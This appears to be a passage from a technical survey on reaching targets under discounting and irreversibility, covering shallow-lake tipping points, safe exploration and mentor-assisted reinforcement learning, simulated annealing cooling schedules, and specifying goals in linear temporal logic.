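One model from growth theory has no such thresholds. Suppose that capital k produces k^0.3 units of output each period, and the planner divides the output between consumption and next period's capital. If the benefit of consumption is its logarithm, the best policy is always to reinvest a fraction 0.3γ of output, where γ is the discount factor. The gap between ln k and its resting value shrinks to 30% of its previous size each period, so an economy that starts with ten times too much capital is within about 6% of the resting level after three periods. The discount factor changes the resting level, which is 0.17 at γ = 0.95 and 0.07 at γ = 0.5, but not whether or how fast the economy approaches it.

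*Turnpike theorems* extend this to economies with many kinds of capital. The name compares the best long-run path to a motorway that drivers join from wherever they live. If γ is close enough to 1, the problem is strictly concave and some technical conditions hold, optimal paths from all starting points converge. Strict concavity means, roughly, that any two different plans can be mixed, and that the mixture is worth more than the average of the two plans' values.

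The lake does not meet this condition. Halfway between Wagener's two resting states, x is 1.05 and the loading is 0.147. A lake at 1.05 loses only 0.053 units of phosphorus per unit of time, net of the feedback, so at that loading the phosphorus would keep rising. The two resting plans therefore cannot be mixed. Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener note that Dechert and Nishimura found the same effect of non-concavity in a growth model in 1983. In that model, the discount rate determines whether capital converges to a positive level from every start, to zero from every start, or to either one depending on the start.

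### Cycles and chaos

Even a concave problem may have no resting state that attracts the planner. Suppose a farmer divides each year's labour between planting for next year and harvesting what grew from last year's planting. The year's payoff is √(x(1 − y)), where x is the share of labour that went into planting last year and y is the share that goes into planting this year. The best choice is

y = γ²(1 − x) / (x + γ²(1 − x)).

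Applying this rule twice gives back x. With γ = 0.9 and a start of x = 0.8, the farmer plants with 17% of the labour in one year and 80% in the next, and alternates between the two forever. A different start gives a different cycle, and only a start at 0.47 keeps the share constant. Such cycles occur at every γ below 1. The turnpike theorem does not apply because doubling both kinds of labour doubles the payoff, so the payoff is concave but not strictly concave.

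Heavy discounting can prevent convergence even when the payoff is strictly concave. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio proved in 1986 that practically any smooth rule for choosing the next state, including a chaotic one, is optimal for some strictly concave payoff and some low discount factor. We can build an example with the rule y = 4x(1 − x), where x and y are now any states between 0 and 1.

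1. Let W(x, y) = 4x(1 − x)y − y²/2 − 15x². For a given x, W is largest at y = 4x(1 − x).
2. Call this largest value V(x), and define the payoff as W(x, y) − γV(y).
3. The payoff now plus γ times the value of the next state is then W(x, y), so the chaotic rule is optimal.
4. At γ = 0.01, the subtracted term is small enough to leave the payoff strictly concave.

Under this rule, a small difference between two starts doubles at each step on average, so a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. The agent follows its optimal policy in a world it knows perfectly, yet from almost every start it never settles. But a planner with γ = 0.01 gives the next step's reward only 1% of the weight of the current one, so a designer is much more likely to meet a threshold like the lake's than this kind of chaos.

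### Testing the target and the starting point

The planner can fail to reach a designer's target of a clear lake in two ways. At δ = 0.10, the clear state isn't optimal from any starting point. At δ = 0.03, it is optimal only if the lake starts below 0.85. The designer can tell these failures apart by starting the planner at the target. If the planner leaves, the objective or the discount rate has to change. If it stays, the designer still has to find out which other starting points lead there, and a test from a clean lake would not reveal the threshold.

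In Wagener's example, a discount rate of δ = 0.01 is low enough that the planner cleans up the lake from every starting state. But some targets are not optimal at any positive rate. For a fish stock of 0.7 K to be optimal, an owner without harvesting costs would need a discount rate of −2%. For the lake with b = 0.6, Mäler and colleagues find that the polluted state is best even without discounting if c is 0.36 or less.

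A patient planner also cannot clean up a lake whose pollution is physically irreversible. If b is 0.5 or less, a polluted lake stays polluted even if the loading stops completely. With b = 0.49, a lake that starts above 0.82 can never get below that level. Wagener identifies a range of parameters for which the clear state is better, but a planner who does not discount can reach it only if the lake has not already flipped.

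The other response is to impose a hard limit. If the law forbids fishing whenever the stock is below 0.7 K, even an owner with a 10% discount rate will fish down to the limit and then catch only the annual growth. Such a limit is necessary when the optimum lies outside what ecologists call the *safe operating space*, the range of policies that can support a sustainable state. Gromov and Upmann (2021) point out in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* that an optimal policy need not lie inside it.

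For the lake, the effect of a limit depends on whether it applies to the loading or to the phosphorus. With b = 0.6, capping the loading at 0.1 is not enough, because a polluted lake stays polluted at that loading. A cap of 0.085 clears the lake from any starting level, but a lake that starts at 1.5 and receives the full 0.085 takes about 90 units of time to fall to 0.35. Gromov and Upmann report simulations of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin in which recovery could take longer than a human lifetime without substantial changes in soil management. A limit on the phosphorus, such as x ≤ 0.5, protects a lake that is already clear, but a polluted lake already exceeds it, so the designer must also specify how quickly the planner has to bring the lake back within the limit.

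Any limit needs a safety margin, because an optimal planner often operates close to the tipping point. In the undiscounted problem with b = 0.6 and c = 1, the best loading is only about 2% below the level at which the lake flips. Gromov and Upmann describe a model with random loading in which the lake may eventually become polluted even under the policy meant to keep it clear. *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem* (2024) proves a version of Arrhenius's law, originally a rule about the speed of chemical reactions, for controlled systems with Skiba points and small random disturbances. In the law's simplest form, the average time before the lake crosses from one state to the other grows like e^(B/σ²), where σ is the size of the disturbances and B measures the height of the barrier between the states. If B/σ² is 5, doubling σ shortens this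 time by a factor of about 43.

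## A learner in a world with irreversible mistakes

The planners of the fishery and the lake knew exactly how their worlds worked. An agent that has to learn this faces a further problem, because sometimes it can find out what an action does only by taking it.

### Two doors

Suppose that every day an agent can go through one of two identical-looking doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 unit of reward before returning the next day. The other leads to a trap, a room with no exit and no reward. In world A the left door is the good one, and in world B the right door is.

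If the agent chooses the left door on the first day with probability p and the right door otherwise, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B. These add up to 1, so the chance is at least 50% in at least one of the worlds. Refusing both doors is safe but earns nothing in either world. No learning algorithm can do better, because the agent sees no evidence until it has chosen.

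The example comes from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), which uses it to show that guarantees about *regret* need further assumptions. Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the actual world minus the agent's. Researchers usually say that an agent learns if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that regret per step goes to zero. In the two-door example, regret in one of the worlds is at least 500 after 1,000 days and at least 1,000 after 2,000 days.

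Raising the discount factor repaired the machine and stabilized the doubling error, but here, whatever γ is, the agent loses at least half of the attainable reward in one of the worlds. Evidence before the choice would help. If the agent can listen at the doors first, and each attempt gives the right answer 80% of the time, the majority of eleven attempts is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But the designer has to know that such evidence will be available.

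### A shop that settles on the wrong price

Even without traps, a discounting agent can fail to learn which action is best. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that can charge either of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at each. This is like choosing between two arms of a slot machine with unknown payout probabilities. The shop can change its price at any time, so it can correct any mistake. Yet a shop that maximizes its expected discounted profit has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever.

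We can see why in a simpler case with two arms. The familiar arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the agent knows this. The new arm gives a reward of 1 either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Each reward from the new arm multiplies the odds that it is the good kind by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. If the first three tries fail, the odds are 1 to 64. The agent would need several more tries to find out whether it has just been unlucky. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss from those tries outweighs the small chance of a lasting gain.

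The agent therefore switches to the familiar arm. Playing that arm reveals nothing about the new one, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it never goes back. If the new arm is actually the good kind, and so the better arm, the agent still abandons it if failures ever outnumber successes by three. This happens in the first three plays with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, and at some point with probability (0.2/0.8)³, or about 1.6%.

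| γ | Excess of failures at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good arm forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

A higher γ makes the failure rarer, but no γ below 1 eliminates it. For the machine, any γ above 11/12 was enough. An agent that maximizes average reward could try both arms at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. This would not lower its average, and it would eventually identify the better arm with probability one.

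By its own standards, the discounting agent stopped exploring at the right time, when the expected benefit of further tries no longer outweighed the reward it expected to lose by making them. But a designer who wants the agent to end up with the better arm in every run needs it to explore more than is optimal for discounted reward.

### Acting optimally in the end

A designer might accept early mistakes if the agent eventually acted optimally in whatever world it was in. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give two versions of this requirement. Both use the agent's *value*, which is its expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

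- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its current situation goes to zero in every world of a given class.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Such an agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

The class they consider is very large. It contains every deterministic world that a computer program could simulate.

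Neither version guarantees that the agent reaches a target. An agent in a trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do from there would be better. In the two-door example, even an agent that enters the trap on the first day satisfies both versions. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is probably unavoidable when a world contains inescapable states.

They prove that even so, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these worlds, for any discount function that a computer can calculate. For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose the action "up" pays 1/2 and the action "down" pays 0. Each time the agent plays "down" three times in a row, its value at the start of the run is at least 0.136 below the best attainable, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second world is the same until the last of these runs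 ends, but three more "downs" in a row would then unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this, so it behaves as before and its value stays at or below 0.5, whereas playing "down" three times would have been worth 0.729.

With geometric discounting, weak asymptotic optimality is possible. At each step t, Lattimore and Hutter's policy has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. Otherwise, it acts optimally for the first world in a list of all possible worlds that fits what it has seen. The bursts eventually become long enough to find any reward that matters to the agent, but they take up a shrinking share of its time. No computer could run this policy. Lattimore and Hutter also show that no ordinary deterministic program can be weakly asymptotically optimal, because a world could run the same program to predict the agent's next action and reward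 only the other actions.

Whether weak asymptotic optimality is possible depends on the discount function. Suppose a reward at time k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), so that the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, as it did for the power discounter. At age 1,000, the agent cares about rewards that take 1,000 steps of exploration to unlock, and at age 1,000,000, about rewards that take a million. To find them all, it would have to keep spending a fixed share of its life exploring, so its average loss would never go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights.

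The impossibility result for the strong version applies only to deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) achieves the strong version with an agent called Inq, which acts partly at random and has a horizon that does not keep growing. A random agent can let its probability of exploring fall toward zero and still explore infinitely often, for example with probability 1/t at step t. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects an experiment to change its beliefs a lot. It decides at every step whether to continue an experiment, because committing to long experiments would make its value drop sharply infinitely often.

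### Beliefs that prevent exploration

Inq adds exploration to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a *prior*, which gives every computable world a positive probability. It updates these probabilities as it gains experience and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy forever.

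Suppose the agent earns 0.06 a step by always pulling the left lever, and that the right lever would pay 1 every time. Its prior assigns about 95.2% probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent pulls the left lever but never pays again once it does anything else. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, this world predicts the same observations as the agent's other beliefs taken together, so its probability stays at 95.2%. The right lever can pay at most 1 a step, and only if the agent is not in this world, so its expected reward is at most about 0.048 a step. The agent never tries it because the left lever pays 0.06.

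Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy and any small ε, they can construct a prior under which the agent follows the policy as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so. In their example, an agent predicts a sequence of binary digits and gets only a third of them right. Random guessing would do better, but the agent doesn't try it because it expects the result to be worse.

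Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they point out that there is no accepted way to pick out a natural one. The example of the new arm also shows that an agent with ordinary beliefs can stop exploring too early, though a dogmatic prior makes the problem much worse.

The agent's horizon also affects whether it can learn. The threat of endless punishment cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. An agent whose horizon grows without limit becomes strongly asymptotically optimal without added exploration if it considers only Markov decision processes in which it can always get back to every state. A growing horizon can thus help an agent learn in these simpler worlds, although it can make learning impossible in the class of all computable worlds.

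A common remedy is *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for one effective horizon, and then picks again. After three failures, an agent with the new arm would still pick the "good arm" world about once in 65 draws, so it would eventually return to the arm. The actual world never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps testing the policy that is best for that world. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero in both random and deterministic worlds. Because this guarantee is about the average, the gap need not go to zero in every run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Thompson sampling as a remedy for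 AIXI's dependence on its prior.

Thompson sampling does not solve the two-door problem. An agent that considers both worlds equally likely picks one at random, chooses the corresponding door and enters the trap half the time. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues therefore must also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

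Exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal can be disastrous in a dangerous world. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, including random ones. A world has no "heaven" if the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. They prove that if the actual world has no heaven, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

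An event is *accessible* here if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be infinitely many occasions on which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could not destroy itself could probably do little else.

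The proof shows that the agent has to try everything repeatedly. Suppose a delivery robot regularly comes to an icy bridge.

1. Assume that the robot crosses the bridge at full speed ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is another computable world that is identical up to that point, but in which an eleventh crossing at full speed brings a reward of 1 forever. Everything the robot ever sees is consistent with this world.
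3. In that world, the robot could obtain a value of 1 each time it reached the bridge. Its actual value stays below 1 by a margin that does not shrink to zero, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal there.
4. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot must therefore cross at full speed infinitely often. If each crossing has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving 459 crossings, and it survives infinitely many with probability zero.

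Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality, where the opportunities have to make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

If we read the theorem as a prediction about real agents, its second step is the weak point. Nobody has to take seriously a world where the eleventh crossing brings endless reward, and an agent that ruled out such worlds in advance would have no reason to keep crossing. But it would no longer be asymptotically optimal in every computable world. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, which meant giving up the chance to find out. The theorem is best understood as an argument against making asymptotic optimality a design goal.

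AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 after that, but the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455. It therefore never tries again, even if the second action starts giving rewards at step 200. Stopping is reasonable if further exploration could destroy the agent, but in this example the agent gives up only a single reward of 1/2 by trying.

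### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that somebody resets the world after each attempt. Both assumptions make sense for a game or a simulator, but Kosoy points out that they are unacceptable for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless a simulation reproduces everything important about the real task. Algorithms that explore at random and rely on resets will eventually enter every trap they encounter.

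Another approach limits the agent to actions it can probably undo. This is safe if the agent judges correctly what it can undo, but the agent at the two doors would stay outside forever. It would also refuse any safe step it could not reverse, even if the only route to the target required one.

### Asking for help

An agent can also get the missing information from an advisor who already has it. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can let the advisor choose an action and then watch what happens. The advisor need not always choose well, but must never take an action that permanently lowers the attainable reward, and must have at least some minimum probability of choosing an action that is best in the long run.

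At the two doors, the agent has to ask the advisor only once. If the advisor chooses the left door, the agent knows that it is in world A, because a safe advisor in world B would never choose it. The agent can then choose the left door every day without help.

Kosoy's agent uses a form of Thompson sampling but delegates to an advisor whenever it isn't sure its intended action is safe. It considers an action safe if the advisor might take it in every world the agent still thinks possible. The agent discards worlds whose probability has become very small, so there is a slight risk that it discards the actual one. Kosoy proves that the loss per step is at most proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations usually grows no faster than (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on the loss per step falls to a tenth and the number of delegations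 grows at most about tenfold.

This loss is measured against the best policy followed from the start, so entering a trap counts as a failure. That makes the guarantee much more useful to a designer than asymptotic optimality, but it covers a much smaller class of worlds. The agent must start with a finite list of possible Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states, and the list must include the actual world and a correct description of how the advisor behaves there.

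*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to worlds with infinitely many states. The agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learns from its mentor in one state to similar states. Under standard assumptions from online learning theory, both its regret and the number of times it asks for help grow more slowly than time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world where mistakes are irreversible. The result depends on similarity being a good guide to what is safe. If a dangerous state looks just like a safe one, the agent may not realize that it needs to ask for help.

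### Settling for the mentor's performance

Cohen and colleagues keep the class of all computable worlds and accept a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's actual policy, its value eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor could obtain from the same situation, and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

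The experiment placed Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, the Inq agent and a Thompson sampling agent, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The agents that explored without a mentor continued until they fell into traps. The test was small and the mentor knew every danger, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work with a less knowledgeable mentor.

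Mentee's guarantee compares it with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation. If Mentee enters a trap, a mentor who took over there could do no better, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues concede that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may destroy itself while pursuing what it wrongly believes to be a reward.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognize every danger in time. But a mentor may avoid a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. A mentor with a veto might then let the agent try the sequence, whereas an agent that explores only by deferring to the mentor is unlikely to try it.

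## A search that accepts losses on the way to the best state

A computer that searches for the best circuit layout or delivery route can try a bad candidate without harm, because it only evaluates the candidate and can always go back. But if it accepts only improvements, it gets stuck at the first candidate that has no better neighbour, which may be far from the best. *Simulated annealing* avoids this by accepting some worse candidates, and mathematicians have worked out exactly how tolerant of them it must be.

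*Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) bases its search method on the slow cooling of solids. A metal that cools slowly settles into an arrangement with low energy, while one that cools quickly can freeze in an arrangement with higher energy. In the algorithm, the cost of a state replaces its energy, and we can picture that cost as the state's height in a landscape.

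At each step, the search picks a random neighbour of its current state. If the neighbour is lower or equally high, the search moves there. If the neighbour is higher by d, the search moves there with probability exp(−d/T) and otherwise stays where it is. The *temperature* T falls over time. The search has a 22% chance of accepting a loss of d = 3 at T = 2, but only a 0.25% chance at T = 0.5.

### How deep a valley is

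An example landscape has three states in a row: a valley floor at height 2, a pass at height 5 and the best state at height 0. Each end state's only neighbour is the pass. From the pass, the search picks each side with probability 1/2 and always moves there, because both sides are downhill.

The *depth* of a valley is the smallest climb above its floor that lets the search reach a lower state. Here the valley has a depth of 5 − 2 = 3. If we add a second valley with its floor at 3, separated from the first by a pass at 4, its depth is only 1, because the state at height 2 is already lower. The search must still cross the pass at 5 to reach the best state, but it starts that climb from the floor at 2, so the largest depth is still 3. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) describes this number, roughly, as the largest hill between a local minimum and the global one.

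Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved that if T = c/log(k+1) at step k, the search converges in probability to the best states if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest valley that is not a best one. The theorem assumes that

- there are finitely many states,
- the search can get from any state to any other, and
- if it can get from one state to another without going above some height, it can also get back without going above that height.

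The theorem also covers other schedules in which T falls to zero without ever rising. The search converges if and only if the sum of exp(−D/T) over all steps is infinite, where D is the largest depth. *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing* (Hajek, 1985) describes an earlier result by Geman and Hwang for a continuous version of the algorithm. That result required c to be at least the difference between the highest and lowest points, which would be 5 in our landscape instead of 3.

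### Why the sum decides the matter

With T = c/log(k+1), the chance that a search on the valley floor climbs to the pass at step k is

exp(−3/T) = (k+1)^(−3/c).

For c = 3 this is 1/(k+1). The chance of still not having climbed after n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1),

which goes to zero, so the search is certain to leave eventually. If it falls back into the valley, it will leave again, and each time it has an even chance of coming down on the other side.

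For c = 1.5 the chance of climbing is 1/(k+1)². These chances add up to only about 0.64 over an endless run, and the probability of never climbing is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. Half of all runs that start in the valley therefore stay there forever. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the general case in the same way. The search tries endlessly to escape from the deepest valley, and infinitely many attempts succeed only if their chances of success have an infinite sum.

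The search has more time to escape if the temperature falls slowly. At a constant temperature of 0.25, an escape that requires a climb of 3 takes an average of e¹² steps, or about 163,000. With c = 1.5, the temperature reaches 0.25 after only about 400 steps. After another 163,000 steps, it has fallen to 0.125, where the average wait is about 26 billion steps. With c = 6, the temperature takes about 26 billion steps to reach 0.25, so it hardly changes over the next 163,000.

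Convergence *in probability* means that the chance of being in a best state at step k approaches 1, but the search can still leave that state. The climb out of our best state is 5, so the chance of making it at step k is (k+1)^(−5/c). For c = 3 these chances have a finite sum, and the search leaves the best state only finitely many times. For c = 6 the sum is infinite, so the search leaves infinitely often, but it keeps returning and spends a shrinking share of its time away. The chance of finding it in the valley is about 1% at step one million and continues to fall.

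### No tolerance, constant tolerance and falling tolerance

A search with no tolerance (T = 0) goes downhill from its starting point and stays in the first valley it reaches, so the start determines the result. Repeating the descent from many random starts can work badly, as Hajek shows in his tutorial with an example made of many independent copies of a small landscape. Each copy has states at heights 0, 1 and 2, and height 1 is a local minimum where a descent gets stuck half the time. With 100 copies, the chance that one descent leaves at most 25 of them stuck is about 1 in 3.5 million. By contrast, a search at a suitable constant temperature solves all the copies in an average time that grows only polynomially with their number.

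A search with constant tolerance forgets where it started, but it never settles. In our three-state landscape, the share of time it spends in each place depends on T:

| Temperature T | Long-run share of time in the best state | Average steps from the valley floor to the best state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 11 |
| 1 | 87% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 809 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | about 326,000 |

At a lower temperature T, the search spends more time in the best state but takes longer to get there. The waiting time grows exponentially as T falls, following the same law as the time random disturbances take to push the lake from one state to the other.

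A falling tolerance combines the advantages of both, provided it falls slowly enough. With c = 3, the chance of being in the best state goes to 1 from every starting point. With c = 1.5, the tolerance falls too fast, and the outcome again depends on the start. At least 86% of runs that start in the best state never leave it, but at most half of those that start in the valley ever reach it.

### A guarantee that takes too long

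Suppose the landscape also has states only 0.3 above the best one. To tell them apart reliably, the search needs a temperature of about 0.1 or less. With c = 3, it gets there after e³⁰ steps, or about 10¹³, which would take about four months at a million steps per second. If the deepest valley were 6 deep instead of 3, it would take more than three trillion years. Robini and Reissman (2011), in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, call logarithmic cooling inefficient for most practical problems for this reason. Lowering c enough to make the search practical gives up the guarantee, and the search gets stuck.

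Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the more basic criticism that a practical search can remember the best state it has seen, so what matters is whether it ever visits a best state, not where it ends. By that measure, the long-run guarantee for a completely random walk looks better than the one for annealing. In the three-state landscape, a walk that accepts every move finds the best state in four steps on average. The constants in these guarantees are so large that the guarantees don't show that annealing beats checking every state. The theorem also can't be used to rank algorithms. *Mathematical aspects of the Digital Annealer's simulated annealing algorithm* (2023) proves the same condition for the algorithm used by a specialized computer, and notes that this does not make it better than ordinary annealing.

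*Convergence of the kinetic annealing for general potentials* (2021) points out, for a continuous version of the search, that remembering the best state visited does not help if the search cools too fast. If the search never leaves a valley, it never visits the better states outside it.

### What faster schedules still guarantee

In practice, many programmers use exponential cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 at each step. *A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (2026) includes this schedule, a logarithmic one labelled "slow", and a "fast" one in which T is proportional to 1/(k+1). Neither the exponential nor the "fast" schedule satisfies the condition. With T = 3/(k+1), about 80% of the runs that start in our valley never leave it.

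Catoni (1992), in *Rough Large Deviation Estimates for Simulated Annealing*, nevertheless found a justification for exponential cooling. He asked how small the probability of failure can be after N steps if the cooling schedule can be chosen separately for each N. The answer depends on the *difficulty* of the landscape. For each state that is not a best one, we divide the climb needed to reach a best state by the state's height above a best state. The difficulty is the largest of these ratios. From the worst starting point, the probability of failure can fall no faster than roughly N^(−1/difficulty) as N grows, and exponential schedules can achieve this rate.

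The three-state landscape has a difficulty of 3/2. Suppose it also has a shallow valley on the far side of the best state, with its floor at 0.3 and a depth of 0.3. This valley's ratio is 1, so the difficulty remains 3/2, and a run about 2.8 times as long halves the probability of failure. Under the logarithmic schedule with c = 3, the chance of being in the shallow valley falls only as k^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

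Exponential cooling works better because the search only needs to accept large losses early on. While the temperature is high, it can climb out of the deep valley and reach the best state. Later, it only has to climb out of the shallow valley, and a climb of 0.3 is still fairly likely at temperatures that rule out a climb of 3. The logarithmic schedule stays warm enough for the large climb until the end.

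Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed this separation of scales when they used annealing to find a short tour through cities grouped in nine regions. Below a temperature of 0.4, the long steps between regions no longer changed, but the route within each region kept improving. They found their annealing schedules by trial and error.

An exponential cooling schedule has to be chosen to fit the length of the run. If the search continues forever on one such schedule, the sum in Hajek's condition is finite and the search can get stuck in a valley that doesn't contain the best state. To make failure less likely, the programmer has to start again with slower cooling.

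Other researchers have changed the algorithm itself. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) proves convergence for schedules such as T = (t+1)^(−α), with α below 1, if a constant that replaces the depth is zero or negative. *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization via Simulated Annealing* (2026) studies a continuous search with extra variables that act like momentum. But the search's guaranteed rate has the same exponent as the rate for simpler versions, and that exponent still depends on the height of the barrier.

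Annealing has had mixed results in practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review experiments in which annealing with exponential cooling found ways to divide graphs into two parts that were up to about 5% better than those found by the best traditional methods in the same computing time. But on the travelling salesman problem, it consistently did worse than a specialized algorithm. They found no convincing theoretical argument that a falling temperature is better than a well-chosen constant one.

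Besides depth, a scarcity of good solutions can also make a search difficult. *The Longest Increasing Subsequence Problem revisited* (2026) reports that logarithmic cooling found the best solution to a problem of size 4,096, while searches that started at a low temperature got trapped. The paper attributes the trapping to this scarcity, not to high barriers. The slowly cooled search had built most of its solution before moves that improved it became rare.

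### From a search to an agent

For an agent, as for a search, the losses it must accept depend on the hardest single climb between its starting point and the target. If it stops accepting them too soon, its starting point can determine where it ends up. Accepting losses at random is useful when nobody knows what lies beyond the pass, but an agent that knows the landscape doesn't need to. If its loss at every step equals the height of its state, it can lose 5 once by crossing or 2 at every step by staying, which is the same kind of choice as with the machine repair. It therefore crosses on purpose if γ is above 0.6.

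The bad states the search visits also do it no harm. At T = 0.5, it climbs to the pass twice on average before it first comes down on the right side, and the failed climb wastes only computing time, whereas a robot might waste fuel or damage itself. The search can also calculate a neighbour's height before deciding whether to go there, which the agent at the two doors could not do.

The most important difference is that an agent may be unable to go back. Suppose the pass also leads to a trap at height 4, and the search picks each of the three ways down with equal probability. With c = 3, a search that starts in the valley is certain to leave it and is equally likely to enter the trap or the best state first. With c = 6, the search keeps climbing out of the best state and eventually enters the trap with probability one. A search with no tolerance would have stayed at height 2. Hajek's theorem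 excludes this case by assuming that the search can get from any state to any other.

A designer with an accurate simulator can avoid these risks by having the agent anneal over plans in the simulator instead of acting in the world. The search still accepts worse plans along the way, but the agent never carries them out. Even the best plan may involve a real loss on the way to the target, and whether the agent can recover from it depends on how accurate the simulator is.

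## Writing "reach the target and stay there" as a reward

In the cases so far, the designer expressed the target through rewards or costs, and an agent could do well by that measure without reaching the target. The designer can instead state the target itself in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking software for errors. An LTL formula is either true or false of an entire endless run, and the agent's task is to make it true with the highest possible probability. But most learning algorithms need a reward at every step, so the designer has to translate the formula into rewards, and the agent may end up with a different goal.

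### Four formulas

An LTL formula combines statements about the current state, such as "the robot is docked", with operators that refer to time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first three examples below come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021).

| Formula | True if | Task |
|---|---|---|
| G up | the pole is up at every step | balancing a pole on a cart |
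| F goal | the car is at the goal at some step | driving a weak car out of a valley |
| F G up | from some step on, the pendulum is always up | swinging a pendulum up and holding it there |
| G F charger | the robot is at the charger again and again, forever | patrolling a building |

Designers who talk about reaching a target usually mean the third formula, which requires the world to enter the target at some point and then stay there. The patrol robot does not satisfy F G charger, because it keeps leaving the charger. Designers can also join formulas with "and", "or" and "not". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses "(F G goal) and (G not trap)" for an agent that has to settle in the target without ever entering a trap.

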